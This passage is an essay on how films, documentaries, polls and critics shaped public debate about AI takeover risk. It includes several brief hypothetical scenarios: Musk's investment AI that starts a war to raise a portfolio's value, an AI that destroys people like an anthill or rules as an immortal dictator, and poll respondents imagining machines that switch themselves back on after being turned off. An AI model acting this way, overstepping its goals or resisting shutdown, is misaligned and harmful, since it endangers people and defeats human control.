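- Michael Littman, a computer scientist, calls it unrealistic that computers will suddenly wake up and turn on people.

Littman's objection addresses the fear that machines will awaken, but not the problem of misspecified goals. Autor mostly discusses jobs. Hawkins disagrees with Bostrom directly, but his reassurance that people could change direction assumes that a dangerous AI would let them, which Omohundro disputes. Horvitz's forecast could come true only if somebody did the kind of safety work the open letter requested, so he was closer to Musk's side than his place on the list suggests.

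The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known version of Littman's point in November 2014. He wrote that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, because people were confusing real progress on narrow tasks with the far harder job of building a machine with a will of its own. Brooks had built robots for decades and knew how badly they coped outside the laboratory. But even if his forecast about malevolence was correct, misspecified goals would still be a risk.

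Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued the same month that the idea of AI as a kind of creature was a myth with religious overtones. If a drone kills people, he thought, the problem is what the machine can physically do, whatever its software is called. He said the myth also obscured the work of people who make the software possible, such as the translators whose texts train a translation program. His point about labor holds independently of his point about drones, which is less convincing as an answer to Bostrom because, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out, an AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous.

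Stuart Russell wrote *Of myths and moonshine*, his warning about objectives that leave things out, in reply to Lanier. The title refers to Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an expert who confidently calls something impossible can soon be proved wrong, but not that this usually happens. AI also has a history of confident predictions that proved much too early, including Good's.

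Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, objected mainly to the timing. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he and his colleagues were building to such a danger. In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted his favorite comparison, that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He did, however, expect robots to take people's jobs.

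In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell responded to Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. He said a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Overpopulation would build up slowly and leave time to respond, whereas a lack of air would kill the first arrivals. Ng's comparison fits if AI becomes dangerous gradually and with visible warning, but Russell's is better if people might not recover from the first serious failure.

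Films also gave critics an easy way to dismiss the warnings. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds an example in a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who associates caution about technology with *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*. The association doesn't show that the caution is mistaken, because a sound concern can resemble the plot of a silly film.

### What surveys found about films and fear

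Polls from the period show only limited signs that the coverage frightened people. In April 2015, the Monmouth University Polling Institute found that most Americans expected AI to be bad for jobs and to do little for their quality of life. The CBS News *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) surveyed 1,021 American adults by telephone from February 5 to 9, 2016, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Asked which was the greater threat to humanity, 30% said artificial intelligence and about two-thirds said human intelligence. In another question, 68% thought every device with AI should have an off button, while 15% thought this would be pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on.

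CBS also asked people to choose the best film about AI from a list. *I, Robot* (2004) got 27% and *The Terminator* (1984) got 18%. *Ex Machina*, which had prompted so many articles the year before, got 4%. About one in five people had seen none of the films.

These figures measure taste better than exposure, because someone who saw *Ex Machina* and preferred *The Terminator* counts only toward *The Terminator*. They still suggest that older films had more influence on how the public pictured AI than the films journalists used as news pegs. CBS didn't compare the fears of people who had seen the films with those of people who hadn't, so its poll can't show whether films caused any fear.

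Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The figure combines all three, so the share for films alone could be much smaller. Kelley and colleagues also cite an analysis of the New York Times and related material that found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI. Articles that paired a killer robot with Hawking were therefore probably not typical of news coverage.

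Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. In an experiment summarized on Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half were asked about films first, which reminded them of screen robots before they gave an opinion. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made a difference.

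| What they tested | Effect on opposition to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Calling the weapons "killer robots" | None found |
| Asking about films first | None found in the whole sample |
| Having seen a lot of science fiction | More opposition |
| Having seen a lot, and getting the film questions first | Still more opposition |

Young and Carpenter conclude that most people oppose these weapons because of the weapons themselves. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label didn't change opinions, though it did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. The film articles fit this pattern, because a vivid phrase or a familiar robot may matter more to an editor looking for a story than to readers.

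The experiment had about 500 people in each half, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points, and a small effect might have gone unnoticed. The researchers could control the order of the questions but not which films people had watched. Heavy viewers may oppose autonomous weapons because of the films, or the same interests and politics may lead them both to watch the films and to oppose the weapons. Reminding people of *The Terminator* is also a much weaker treatment than showing it to someone for the first time. The questions were about weapons, so they don't measure fear of superintelligence.

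A later American survey supports the view that Hollywood's influence is modest. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that almost half of Americans used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, and that many were happy to have AI in their daily lives despite decades of films like *The Terminator*.

### Two documentaries with Elon Musk

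Documentaries have more room than news articles to explain an argument, though not all of them use it. Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* (2016) is about the internet, and only one of its ten chapters is about AI. The speakers include internet pioneers, a hacker and people who say wireless signals make them ill. NetScout, a network monitoring company, paid for the film.

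In his interview, Musk explains AI risk more clearly than in his remarks at MIT. He says the main danger is that an AI will follow an objective its owners chose carelessly, not that it will develop a will of its own. In his example, an investment fund tells an AI to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI could do this by betting against consumer companies, buying shares in arms manufacturers and starting a war. The goal is misspecified because it includes the portfolio's value but leaves out peace.

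Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) deals with AI throughout. Anderson (2018) lists 26 speakers in the 78-minute film, which leaves an average of at most three minutes each. They include Russell, Barrat, Max Tegmark and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Ng and Horvitz also appear, so Paine didn't choose only people who feared a takeover.

The film covers several different problems with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* (2018) describes it as jumping from robot assembly lines to bombs delivered by drones to fake news tailored by AI. Nonfics mentions threats to people's existence, freedom and jobs. These problems have different causes and remedies. For example, a factory worker who loses a job to a robot may need retraining or income support, but these would not help against a superintelligence.

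Musk describes two dangers in the film. One is that people happen to obstruct an AI's goal and it destroys them without hatred, as builders destroy an anthill in the way of a road. The other is dictatorship. He points out that past tyrants were human and eventually died, whereas an AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape" (Digital Trends). The anthill resembles the Future of Life Institute's example of ants and a dam, while the dictator is closer to Samaritan.

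Paine also uses clips from old science fiction films, which The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"* describes as "snippets of foreshadowing". The clips can illustrate a fear, but calling them foreshadowing treats a screenwriter's invention as an early sign of something real. They also work against the anthill argument that AI could harm people without hating them, since the machines people remember from films tend to seem hateful.

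Jonathan Nolan is one of the speakers. The Hollywood Reporter's critic, quoted by Telescope Film, found his interview even more valuable than Musk's. Nolan appears alongside Russell, Tegmark and Barrat, which is a documented link between a maker of AI fiction and the risk debate. The film came out two years after *Person of Interest* ended, so his appearance can't show where the Machine or Samaritan came from, but it was two years before Rehoboam appeared in *Westworld*.

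Elon Musk paid for anyone to stream the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) for free on its first weekend. In a press release on BroadwayWorld, he says that its subject is very important and that he wanted a lot of people to see the film. According to the release, the offer ended Saturday at midnight, but Musk tweeted that it ended Sunday night. After that, viewers had to rent or buy the film.

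Musk's payment covered the audience's access, and there is no evidence that he paid for the production or influenced the editing. He had an interest in the film as one of its most prominent speakers and an investor in AI companies. Paine had also followed Tesla in an earlier documentary, *Revenge of the Electric Car*. Viewers had good reason to treat the offer as advocacy, but that doesn't weaken the anthill argument.

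Critics agreed that the film was lively but shallow. The Los Angeles Times called it "breezy to a fault" and thought anyone already following the subject would learn little. The Village Voice found it "awfully simple". Nonfics was more forgiving and argued that the material deserved attention because it seemed so obvious. GeekWire recommended the documentary as an alternative to *A Quiet Place*, a horror film that opened the same weekend, for anyone who wanted "to get really scared about the future".

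### From AlphaGo to The AI Doc

Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017) follows a single event, the March 2016 match in which a DeepMind program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. The film gives a better idea of how AI behaves than most of the films with a wider scope. In the second game, the program made a move that experts at first took for a mistake. In the fourth, Lee found a brilliant move, after which the program played badly and lost.

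The AlphaGo match illustrates two points from the risk debate, although nobody in it is in danger. AlphaGo aimed to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so when it was ahead it would give up points to make the win safer. Spectators who assumed that it was playing for a big lead misread those moves as errors. People can also know a very capable system's goal exactly and still fail to understand its choices, as Bostrom says about predicting a superintelligence.

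*iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, is about who holds power over AI, with much of its attention on surveillance. One of its speakers is Ilya Sutskever, who was building advanced AI himself as chief scientist of OpenAI. He compares the way a very powerful AI might treat people to the way people treat animals. He says people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. This is almost the same argument as Musk's anthill comparison.

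In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, Roher questions both researchers who expect a catastrophe and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. Much of his audience had already used a powerful AI by the time he was filming, whereas Paine had needed clips from old films to show viewers what one might be like.
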